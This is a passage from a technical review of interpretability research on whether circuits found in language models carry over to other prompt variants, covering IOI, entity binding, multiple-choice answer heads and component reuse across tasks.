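| Addition | three phrasings in words | two or three numbers | symbols or words |
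| Sequence completion | none | three lengths of pattern | none |

Some of these versions change more than the form of the sentence. In the passive IOI prompt, "John was given a drink by", the missing person is the giver instead of the recipient.

For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts. They compared only variants that differed along one axis, which gave 136 pairs, counting each pair once per model.

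A transfer failed if the frozen circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the target variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences in faithfulness between 2,000 pairs of resampled test sets. Each pair of variants uses the larger of its two floors. The median floor was 0.056.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
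|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The totals also look worse than the results for individual transfers. Each pair involves two transfers, and 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded.

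### How large were the failures?

A circuit can fail to transfer under this rule by a tiny margin. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way because addition had very low noise floors, but none of its frozen circuits scored more than 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit. For practical purposes, the addition circuits transferred in both directions for all five pairs.

The rule also has no penalty for scores above 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the eight-box circuit scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit's effect was nearly twice the model's. The opposite error occurs in one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. On prompts about the third of eight boxes, the third-box circuit scored 1.08 and the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96. The rule counts this as a failed transfer, although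 the eighth-box circuit matched the model better, since its score was closer to 1.

Another limitation is that the noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on separate halves of one variant's data, the overlap was only 0.58. They don't report how much two such circuits differ in faithfulness. If the difference is typically about 0.05, some of the smaller failures are unrelated to the variant.

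Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, close to the 0.58 for split halves. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an overlap of 0.36, and swapping them left both scores unchanged to two decimal places. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the third and eighth boxes had a higher overlap of 0.46, but the third-box circuit fell 0.54 short on eighth-box prompts.

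The most consistent two-way failure was between names and letters in IOI, and it occurred in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. But the letter prompts also have a different structure: "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person". The word before the blank, "Person", also appears before both candidates, which gives the model a cue that the name prompts lack. Prompts with a title before each name ("Dr Smith and Dr Jones") would help show whether the letters or the repeated word caused the failure.

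The variant with an extra sentence about the indirect object resembles the DoubleIO prompts of Nainani and colleagues, on which the 26-head IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG circuit for ordinary two-person prompts did not outperform the model on the longer prompts, scoring 0.61 there and 0.73 on the ordinary ones. This fits the explanation that the 26-head circuit outperformed the model because it switched heads off at particular positions, which EAP-IG circuits don't do. The two studies used different formulas and ablations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

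### Asking about the first box or the last

In the position variants of entity binding, every prompt lists eight objects: "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H, …, the egg is in box V. Box E contains the". Only the box named in the final sentence changes. In P1 prompts it is the first box listed, and in P8 prompts it is the last. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B are as follows.

| Test prompts | Circuit found on the same position | Circuit found on P1 | Circuit found on P8 |
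|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| P2 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| P3 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| P4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| P5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| P6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| P7 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| P8 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Rai and colleagues write that the circuit found on P1 drops from 0.93 on P1 to 0.27 on P8. But their full table lists that circuit's score on P1 as 0.80, and 0.93 is the score on P8 of the circuit found on P8. The 0.66 loss they report is therefore the gap between the two circuits on P8.

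Most of the P1 circuit's loss comes in a single step, between the seventh box and the eighth, although they describe transfer as weakening with distance. The circuits for P2, P3 and P5 also score below 0.4 on P8, but the P8 circuit works reasonably well at every position. Handling the last box seems to require something extra.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Earlier researchers had argued that models answer such questions by position, identifying that the question concerns, say, the second item and retrieving the answer from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more mechanisms. The lexical mechanism looks for the answer next to the word used in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that the model set up earlier, which points to the answer itself.

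They separated the three with a patching experiment. The original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original one, at a layer where the model has identified what to retrieve but has not yet retrieved it. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

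- The positional mechanism carries "second item", so the model should answer "jam".
- The lexical mechanism carries "Ann", so the model should answer "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to "pie", so the model should answer "pie".

With 20 items in Gemma-2 2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There its signal spread over neighbouring items, and the other mechanisms made up for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a model of the score that item i receives:

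Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the three mechanisms point to, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The w terms are learned weights. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position and is largest towards the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 for position alone. The same broad pattern held in nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B.

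If the mixture changes along the list, a circuit found at one position may well miss edges that matter at another. In the box prompts, each object comes before its box letter, and a transformer can't pass information backwards, so the object's position can't store the letter for a lexical lookup. The middle boxes should therefore depend more on the reflexive mechanism.

However, this doesn't explain the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. If the first and last boxes both relied on the same positional mechanism, the P1 circuit should do better on P8 than the circuits for the middle boxes. But it scores 0.27, while the P3, P4 and P6 circuits score 0.39, 0.63 and 0.51. Perhaps the model identifies the last item differently, for instance by how recent it is. Repeating the patching experiment with only the P1 circuit active would show which of the three signals it carries.

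### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for a one-way result. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two mechanisms may be different but share some parts.

In IOI, the three-person circuit plausibly contains the edges that matter most for two-person prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.98 on those prompts, while the two-person circuit itself scored 0.90. On three-person prompts, the two-person circuit scored 0.57 and the three-person circuit scored 0.98. A model that can exclude two people presumably has what it needs to exclude one. The three-person circuit can't contain the whole two-person circuit, though, because the two are different sets of the same size, each with 5% of the edges.

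Apparent one-way transfer may only mean that EAP-IG found a better circuit on one variant than on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the BABA order, in which the subject's name comes first, scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as much as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, far below the BABA circuit's 0.85, but it is mediocre on both kinds of prompt. Franco and colleagues found that this model's IOI circuits split by name order, and these scores neither confirm nor contradict that.

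One could tell these cases apart by counting how many edges must be added to the failing circuit to restore its performance. Adding one MLP block and two heads to the greater-than circuit recovered most of its performance on number lists, which suggests that the model uses an extended version of the same mechanism. If a circuit needed thousands of new edges, a separate mechanism would be more plausible.

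### One circuit for two tasks

Researchers often pool several templates before looking for a circuit. Rai and colleagues tested whether a high faithfulness score on pooled prompts means that one mechanism handles them all. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, half from each of two different tasks, and compared the resulting circuit with circuits found on each task alone. These are the scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B.

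| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as the separate circuit for that task, even though each separate circuit was almost useless on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. The method had evidently combined two sets of edges, which the faithfulness scores would not have shown.

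The result held for all ten combinations of model and tasks with EAP-IG, and for the one combination checked by patching every edge. With plain EAP, it held for seven of nine combinations. In one exception, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so pooling can also produce a circuit that scores poorly on part of the data.

The mixed circuit had no more edges than either separate circuit. A 5% circuit can therefore contain two mechanisms, at least for tasks this simple. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, and in Llama-3.1-8B it is roughly 50,000. With a tighter limit, the circuit might include only one of the mechanisms.

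The tasks needn't be mixed in equal proportions. When IOI prompts made up 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found on the mixture in GPT-2 small was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone. A circuit found on pooled templates could therefore be faithful to all of them, including the less common ones, even if the model handles them in several ways. It might still fail on a new template that the model handles with yet another mechanism, and its high score on the pool would not predict that failure.

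### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and finding a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their implementation, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
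3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis.
4. Group the prompts with k-means clustering, which puts similar records together.
5. Run EAP-IG on each group.

On mixtures of tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from a single task in all three models, though it had no task labels. Random splits of the same prompts produced circuits that were faithful to all the tasks, like the mixed circuits above.

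Within a task, DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. All the prompts in the IOI pairs fell into groups dominated by one variant, as did 87–99% of those in the entity-binding pairs, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. But different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern in one more. Random splits also produced some division of this kind in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random splitting.

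Choosing the number of groups is another problem. Within a task, Rai and colleagues set it to the number of variants they had written, a number that someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know. Their automatic rule split the data too finely, producing a median of 10 groups when there were only two or three variants. There is also no established way to assign a new prompt to a group.

Some of the groupings agree with other evidence. GPT-2 small's IOI prompts separated roughly by name order, as Franco and colleagues had found with a different method, while ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group in both larger models. Prompts with commas never separated from prompts with periods, so the method doesn't respond to every visible difference. For the box positions, it separated the first and last boxes (P1 and P8) from the middle boxes, which it mixed together, roughly as the account of Gur-Arieh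 and colleagues would predict. But it also put P1 and P8 in different groups, which again suggests that the model treats the first and last boxes differently.

### Do stable circuits mean that the model generalizes?

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether the stability of a model's circuits can predict how well the model itself generalizes, rather than whether an explanation of the model carries over to other prompts. The idea is that a model with one method for adding numbers should cope with longer numbers better than a model that learns a new method for every length, which must eventually meet a length it has no method for.

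Sun avoids choosing a cut-off for the circuit and works with a "soft circuit", which assigns every edge e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(M without e) − L(M)]

L is the performance measure and M is the model, so the score is the average change in L when one removes the edge. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score on each and computes the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between randomly drawn subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task into subtasks, the stability is the lowest of their averages. One drawback is that the correlation gives every edge equal weight, although most edges hardly matter and their order is probably mostly noise.

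The first case study divided addition in Gemma-2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. When the threshold for a match was a correlation of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. One contained sums of two equally long numbers, and others were distinguished by which number was longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks merged into one family, so the number of families depends heavily on the threshold.

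Addition gives the same answer in either order, so Sun expected a model that understood it to treat both orders alike. But Gemma-2 2B was right on 70% of sums with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, and on 47% with the order reversed. However, circuits and accuracy match only loosely. Sums of an eight-digit and a one-digit number fell into different families depending on the order, but accuracy was 69% in one order and 71% in the other. Within the equal-length family, accuracy fell from 95% for one-digit numbers to 22% for eight-digit numbers.

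The second case study shows that stability isn't always desirable. In a logical expression that contains only "not", parentheses never change the value. Yet the language model phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. Once "and" is allowed, parentheses can change the value, because "not (True and False)" is true while "not True and False" is false. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its accuracy was much the same with and without parentheses. Since different circuits accompanied failure in one case and success in the other, one has to know the task to say which to expect.

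In a third study, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports statements raised both accuracy and stability. But Sun divided those prompts at random, so the stability score measures sampling variation, not the effect of different kinds of prompt.

This evidence is correlational, and Sun describes the link to failures of generalization as only potentially causal. The IOI results of Rai and colleagues are a counterexample to any strong version of the claim. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer on 100% of their test prompts, both with names and with letters, although neither circuit transferred fully to the other kind of prompt. A model can therefore solve two versions of a task perfectly even when a circuit found on one only partly explains how it solves the other.

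## Do Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads work when the answer letters change?

Researchers can change the letters that label a multiple-choice question's options without changing the question, the answers or their order, which is a smaller change than most of the variants above. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They found attention heads that pick out the correct letter and described what those heads respond to, but the description was only partly accurate when they changed the letters.

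### The heads that find the right letter

The questions come from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. Each prompt gives the subject, the question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the right option and find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter, using six subjects on which it does well.

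Smaller versions of Chinchilla contain some of the knowledge needed to answer the questions but can't identify the correct letter. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, but reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. It was also the only one of three sizes to beat chance when the task was just to find the option that matched a given word.

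To find the responsible components, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the model's output matrix, which gives its direct contribution to each letter's logit. They then subtracted its average contribution across the four letters to isolate how much it favoured one letter over the others. By this measure, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 MLP blocks were important. Together these 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question's answer.

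Some of the 32 heads spread their attention evenly over the labels, and some attend mainly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is. The correct-letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise the logit of the letter there. One of them, head 62 in layer 40, has the largest direct effect of any component.

The correct-letter heads get information about which option is right from other heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers. The main content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, attends from the last token to the end of the right option's text, and its output affects their queries. The letter they copy comes from a diffuse set of MLP blocks acting at the label. This part of the circuit is less certain, and it remains unexplained why patching almost any of the 45 components individually had a negative effect on the right letter's logit when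 the right answer was B.

### Reducing the heads to three dimensions

A list of heads doesn't specify the information they use. To narrow that down, Lieberum and colleagues collected each correct-letter head's query at the last token and its keys and values at the four labels, over 1,024 prompts. They split every query q and key k into its average, marked μ, and the part specific to the case, marked δ. The attention score then has four terms:

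q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Only the last term carried significant information about which label was correct. They applied singular value decomposition to the δ parts and kept three dimensions, which captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in the queries and keys. For the values, which they did not centre, three dimensions captured 80–90%. For comparison, the matrices through which these heads read and write values have rank 128.

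The reduced heads performed as well as the originals on standard questions. Their direct effect on the logits was largely the same with queries, keys and values all compressed. In a second test, the researchers compressed only the queries and keys. They computed attention from one question's compressed queries and keys, then imposed it on the heads while the model read another question. This moved the model towards the first question's answer as effectively as the uncompressed attention did.

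Geometry also gives a reason to expect three dimensions. Every prompt contains each label once, so the four average keys sum to zero after centring and can span at most three dimensions. The keys formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Any code that keeps four labels equally distinct would have this shape, so the compression shows that the heads need little more than a way to tell the labels apart. The code could represent the label's position in the list or the letter itself. Standard questions can't distinguish the two, because A is always first and C is always third.

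### "Nth item in an enumeration"

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the code stands for an item's place in the list, a feature they call "Nth item in an enumeration". The question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" might have the options "(A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth". With random letters, these become "(O) Venus (E) Mars (B) Mercury (P) Earth".

| | Labels A, B, C, D | Labels O, E, B, P |
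|---|---|---|
| Right answer | C | B |
| If the heads match the place in the list | The query for "third item" matches C | The query for "third item" matches B |
| If the heads match the letter | The query for "C" matches C | The query for "C" matches no label |

The three dimensions found on A to D worked only partly when the options were labelled with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P. The compressed attention did significantly worse than the full attention and recovered between a third and half of the loss (the negative log probability of the right letter). It should have worked as well as on A to D if the enumeration hypothesis were the whole explanation, and recovered almost nothing under a pure letter code, so neither hypothesis fits the result on its own. Changing the punctuation between the options, or deleting the opening sentence about the subject, made no significant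 difference.

The queries and keys suggest what went wrong. For head 62 in layer 40, the keys of the new labels pointed in nearly the same directions as the keys of A to D, and the queries usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original clusters. But both were shorter along those directions, and shorter still when the labels were numbers. The attention score is a product of the two, so shrinking either one lowers it. Suppose the right label normally scores 4 points above the other three, which gives it 95% of the attention among the labels. If the query and the keys all shrink by half without changing direction, the lead falls to 1 point and the share to 48%.

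Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation partial because the three dimensions seem to mix a general feature for list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. They also suggest that Chinchilla's training data may have contained far more lists labelled A to D than X, P, B and G, which could make a true enumeration feature weaker on unusual labels. An absolute position code, such as "attend to token 110", is unlikely because the compressed attention transferred between questions of different lengths.

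Shuffling the labels A to D would directly test a place code against a letter code. If the options were labelled C, A, D, B from top to bottom and the third were correct, a place code would select D and a letter code would select C. Random letters don't allow this direct comparison, since C is usually absent. The Chinchilla paper did not include shuffling A to D among its prompt changes.

### Did the heads fail, or only the description?

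When the answer letters are random, the evidence mainly suggests that the three-dimensional description of the heads fails. The same heads' uncompressed attention did better than the three-dimensional version, so the heads must use information that the compression discarded. That information could matter for O, E, B and P even if it doesn't matter for A to D. The result therefore doesn't show that Chinchilla switches to different heads when the letters change.

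With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, however, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute. In an informal check, Lieberum and colleagues found that the values at the number labels looked intact but that the heads barely attended to them, apparently because their queries and keys no longer matched. The numbers may not be the only cause. To avoid tokenization problems, the researchers had also changed "(A)" to the form "1:" and replaced the ending "Answer: (" with a request for the correct number.

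The compressed values also failed on new labels, as expected. A head that copies "B" needs values that represent "B", and values compressed on A to D need not include a direction for O or P. This failure doesn't test the enumeration hypothesis, which is about where the heads attend.

### Other labels in other models

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to open models. They asked each question in 12 forms, placing the right answer in each of the four positions and labelling the options A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X or 1/2/3/4. Besides MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, they used a task that needs no outside knowledge: the prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four colours. Most of the models, including some with only 1.5 billion parameters, could do this task with all three sets of labels. Chinchilla's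 trouble with number labels is evidently not a general limit of language models, and the skill no longer requires 70 billion parameters.

They then patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, between two versions of a question that put the right answer in different places. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector at layer 24 was enough to change the model's choice from one letter to another. A single attention head in that layer caused most of this effect.

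When the two prompts used different labels, the decisive layer moved. Vectors copied from a Q/Z/R/X or O/E/B/P prompt decisively promoted the new letter only from layer 29 onwards, as did vectors copied from an A/B/C/D prompt into a 1/2/3/4 prompt with the right answer in the same position. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. This would explain why copying layer 24 between prompts with the right answer in the same position didn't change the symbol, since both vectors would encode the same position.

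They also projected the vector at each layer onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it favoured. With random letters as labels, Olmo and Qwen2.5-1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though these letters need not appear in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layers 29 and 23 respectively. With 1/2/3/4, Olmo did not go through this first stage. The models thus seem to default to A to D, and a later step overrides this when the labels are unusual. Something similar in Chinchilla could explain why its heads' behaviour is partly letter-specific, but nobody has tested this.

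These experiments locate the layers that matter, but they don't test the enumeration hypothesis as directly as they could. The most informative patch would change both the right answer's position and the answer letters. If the right answer is third in an A/B/C/D prompt and first in a Q/Z/R/X prompt, copying layer 24 from the A/B/C/D prompt into the Q/Z/R/X prompt should make the model answer "R", which isn't the right answer to either prompt.

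### Position and letter in the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods that makes this kind of comparison possible. It includes 260 questions about the colours of objects and several thousand school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its counterfactual prompts change the answer symbols or the order of the options. One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the piece of an activation that holds a particular variable, and it treats the position of the right answer and its letter as separate variables. Patching the position from one prompt into another should make the model give the symbol at that position in the second prompt, whereas patching the letter should make it give the answer symbol from the first.

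*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) says the results support the two-step account. According to its summary, Mueller and colleagues found evidence that models compute an index for the right option and then use it to look up the symbol. In the middle layers, the information about order moves from the right option's label to the last token. This resembles the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in entity binding.

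MIB also scores whole circuits on these tasks, and the scores are good. Each score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results in which standard EAP-IG scored between 0.06 and 0.14 on the colour questions in three models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, it scored 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B. But these circuits were found and tested on the same task, so the scores don't show whether a circuit found with A to D would stay faithful with Q/Z/R/X. GPT-2 small is unsuitable for testing this because it answered only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

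### Shuffling the familiar letters

Wong and colleagues ran the shuffle that would have separated the two codes in Chinchilla, but they used a different method and tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the right option in ARC questions with ordinary labels. Position and letter always agreed in these questions, so a probe could have learned either. They then shuffled the labels, kept the options in their original order, and tested the probes without retraining them.

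| Where the probe reads | Scored against the right position | Scored against the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| The line break after the last option | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails |
| The closing words "Answer: (" | Fails in the late layers | Nearly perfect in the late layers |

Both models therefore represent the right option's position as soon as they have read the options, but represent its letter only just before answering. This is good evidence that a place code is a stage of the computation, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Wong and colleagues patched the directions these probes read, they found almost no effect at the line break after the options and a large effect at the final "(", so the position signal at the line break may be a by-product. Chinchilla's content gatherers, for instance, read the end of the right option's text, and a model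 that works this way could answer without using a summary stored after the list.

Another of their experiments gives stronger causal evidence. A different probe had found a single direction, at the end of each option, that indicates whether the option is right. Suppose white is the right answer and is labelled A, and a second prompt swaps the labels so that white is C and black is A. Transferring the signals from the first prompt to the second by label, so that black received the "right" signal and white the "wrong" one, moved Llama 87% of the way back to answering "A", and Qwen 45%. Transferring them by colour instead had almost no effect.

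Wong and colleagues take this difference to mean that the signal is tied to the symbol, but there is a simpler explanation. White is right in both prompts, so matching by colour replaces one "right" signal with another and should change nothing. Matching by letter gives black the "right" signal, and the model outputs black's current label. On this reading, the signal marks an option as right whatever its letter, and a later step looks up the letter, much as in the enumeration hypothesis.

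But the lookup may not always go through the label token. When Wong and colleagues copied the whole vector from the end of the white option, rather than just the one direction, Llama returned fully to "A" even though white's label was now C. So the vector at the end of an option must also carry the option's letter, and later heads could read it from there. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, by contrast, attend to the labels themselves.

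Shuffling the letters left Llama's representations at the label tokens arranged mainly by place in the list, but it substantially rearranged Qwen's, which suggests that Qwen mixes place in the list with alphabetical order. Chinchilla's heads showed a similar mixture. Wong and colleagues studied the residual stream and left individual heads to future research, so we don't yet know whether the same heads perform the lookup in these two newer models when the letters change.

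## Does the reuse of components across tasks show that a circuit is general?

The tests described so far changed the prompt but kept the task recognisably the same. Circuits would be general in a wider sense if a model solved many different tasks with a small set of reusable components. Several studies report that circuits for different tasks share components. But circuits for unrelated tasks may also share many components, so the amount of sharing means little without a baseline.

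### Indirect objects and colored objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called colored objects. In a typical prompt, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on the table, and the question is what colour the pencil is. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. On every IOI prompt, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. On colored objects, it always named the colour of one of the three objects, but it chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

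They traced both circuits with path patching, starting from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. The two circuits had similar stages.

| Stage | IOI | Colored objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the second "John" | Mostly the same heads find the second "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 indicate which name to avoid | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 indicate which object the question is about |
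| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14 and 16.15 | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower the wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Almost inactive |

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search and report that the IOI and colored objects circuits share 78% of their heads, measured by Jaccard overlap. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both, four appear only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three appear only in the colored objects circuit (the content gatherers). Random sets of 28 and 29 heads from this model would have an overlap of about 4%.

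Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for two less similar tasks, greater-than and naming a country's capital, which provide a better baseline. The greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which 3 (17%) are also in the IOI circuit and 4 (22%) are in the colored-objects circuit. The capitals circuit has 16 components, of which 4 (25%) are in both.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 78%, because they are shares of one circuit and the 78% is a share of two circuits combined. The greater-than and capitals circuits also each include nine MLP blocks, which the IOI and colored-objects circuits could not include because Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads for those tasks. If only heads are counted, the IOI circuit contains 3 of the 9 greater-than heads (33%), 4 of the 7 capitals heads (57%), and 25 of the 28 colored-objects heads (89%). The overlap between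 IOI and colored objects is therefore unusually high, but the baseline is closer to 33–57% than to 17–25%. The heads that IOI shares with the greater-than and capitals circuits are mainly induction heads and mover heads, which would be useful for almost any task that involves finding something in the prompt and copying it.

The overlap also depends on the size of the model. In a preliminary check, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, at least five of the top IOI heads behaved similarly on colored objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, even though they were not among the most important heads for that task. A larger model may have several heads that can perform the same function, and different tasks may rely on different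 ones.

### Forcing four heads to attend to the wrong colours

The three inhibition heads are not part of the colored-objects circuit, but they are active on its prompts. They attend to the colours without focusing on the wrong ones, so their output doesn't usefully direct the mover heads. It even slightly reduces performance, since replacing it with their output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

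Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the inhibition heads received the right input, the mover heads should respond as they do in IOI. They therefore overwrote the attention of the inhibition heads and the negative mover at the last token, so that each head split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with overwritten attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
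| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. But the increase in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the heads attend to colours they already knew were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers should help on almost any task.

The better evidence comes from the mover heads, whose attention the researchers did not directly change. On average, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7%, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads whose contribution rose most tended to be those with the largest direct effect on the answer before the intervention (rank correlation of 0.69).

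The intervention result is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap, which shows only that the same heads matter for both tasks. A head can matter for two tasks while receiving different signals in each, as head 9.9 does on IOI prompts with different name orders. The intervention tested Wang and colleagues' proposal that inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to particular words. They based this proposal on sentences about people in a smaller model, and it correctly predicted the result for colours in a larger one. The prediction would have failed if, for instance, the mover heads responded only to signals about names.

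The result doesn't show that GPT-2 medium normally uses this mechanism for colored objects, because without the intervention the model relies on content gatherer heads. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, while blocking three random heads in the same layers left it at 49.9%. A similar control would be useful for the main intervention. If forcing random heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colors also redirected the mover heads, the effect would not be specific to inhibition heads.

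### Heads that apply a shift learned from examples

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found heads that serve a wider range of tasks. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3, where the shifted answer is 7. With 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time.

Path patching suggested the following mechanism:

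1. At each answer in the examples, one group of heads registers that the number differs from the one the model expected.
2. At the final equals sign, a second group, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, attends back to those answers and writes "add one".
3. A third group, in the last two layers, helps to produce the final answer.

They then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a prompt of correct sums. Accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0%. The model gave the ordinary sum every time, so the ablation had removed the extra step but left addition intact. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

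To check what the heads write, Ye and colleagues added their output to a prompt that only requires repeating a number, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". Each head had a different effect. Head 39.7, for example, raised the logit of the next number up, while head 24.9 lowered the logit of the number itself. Together, the six heads and three weaker ones made the model add one.

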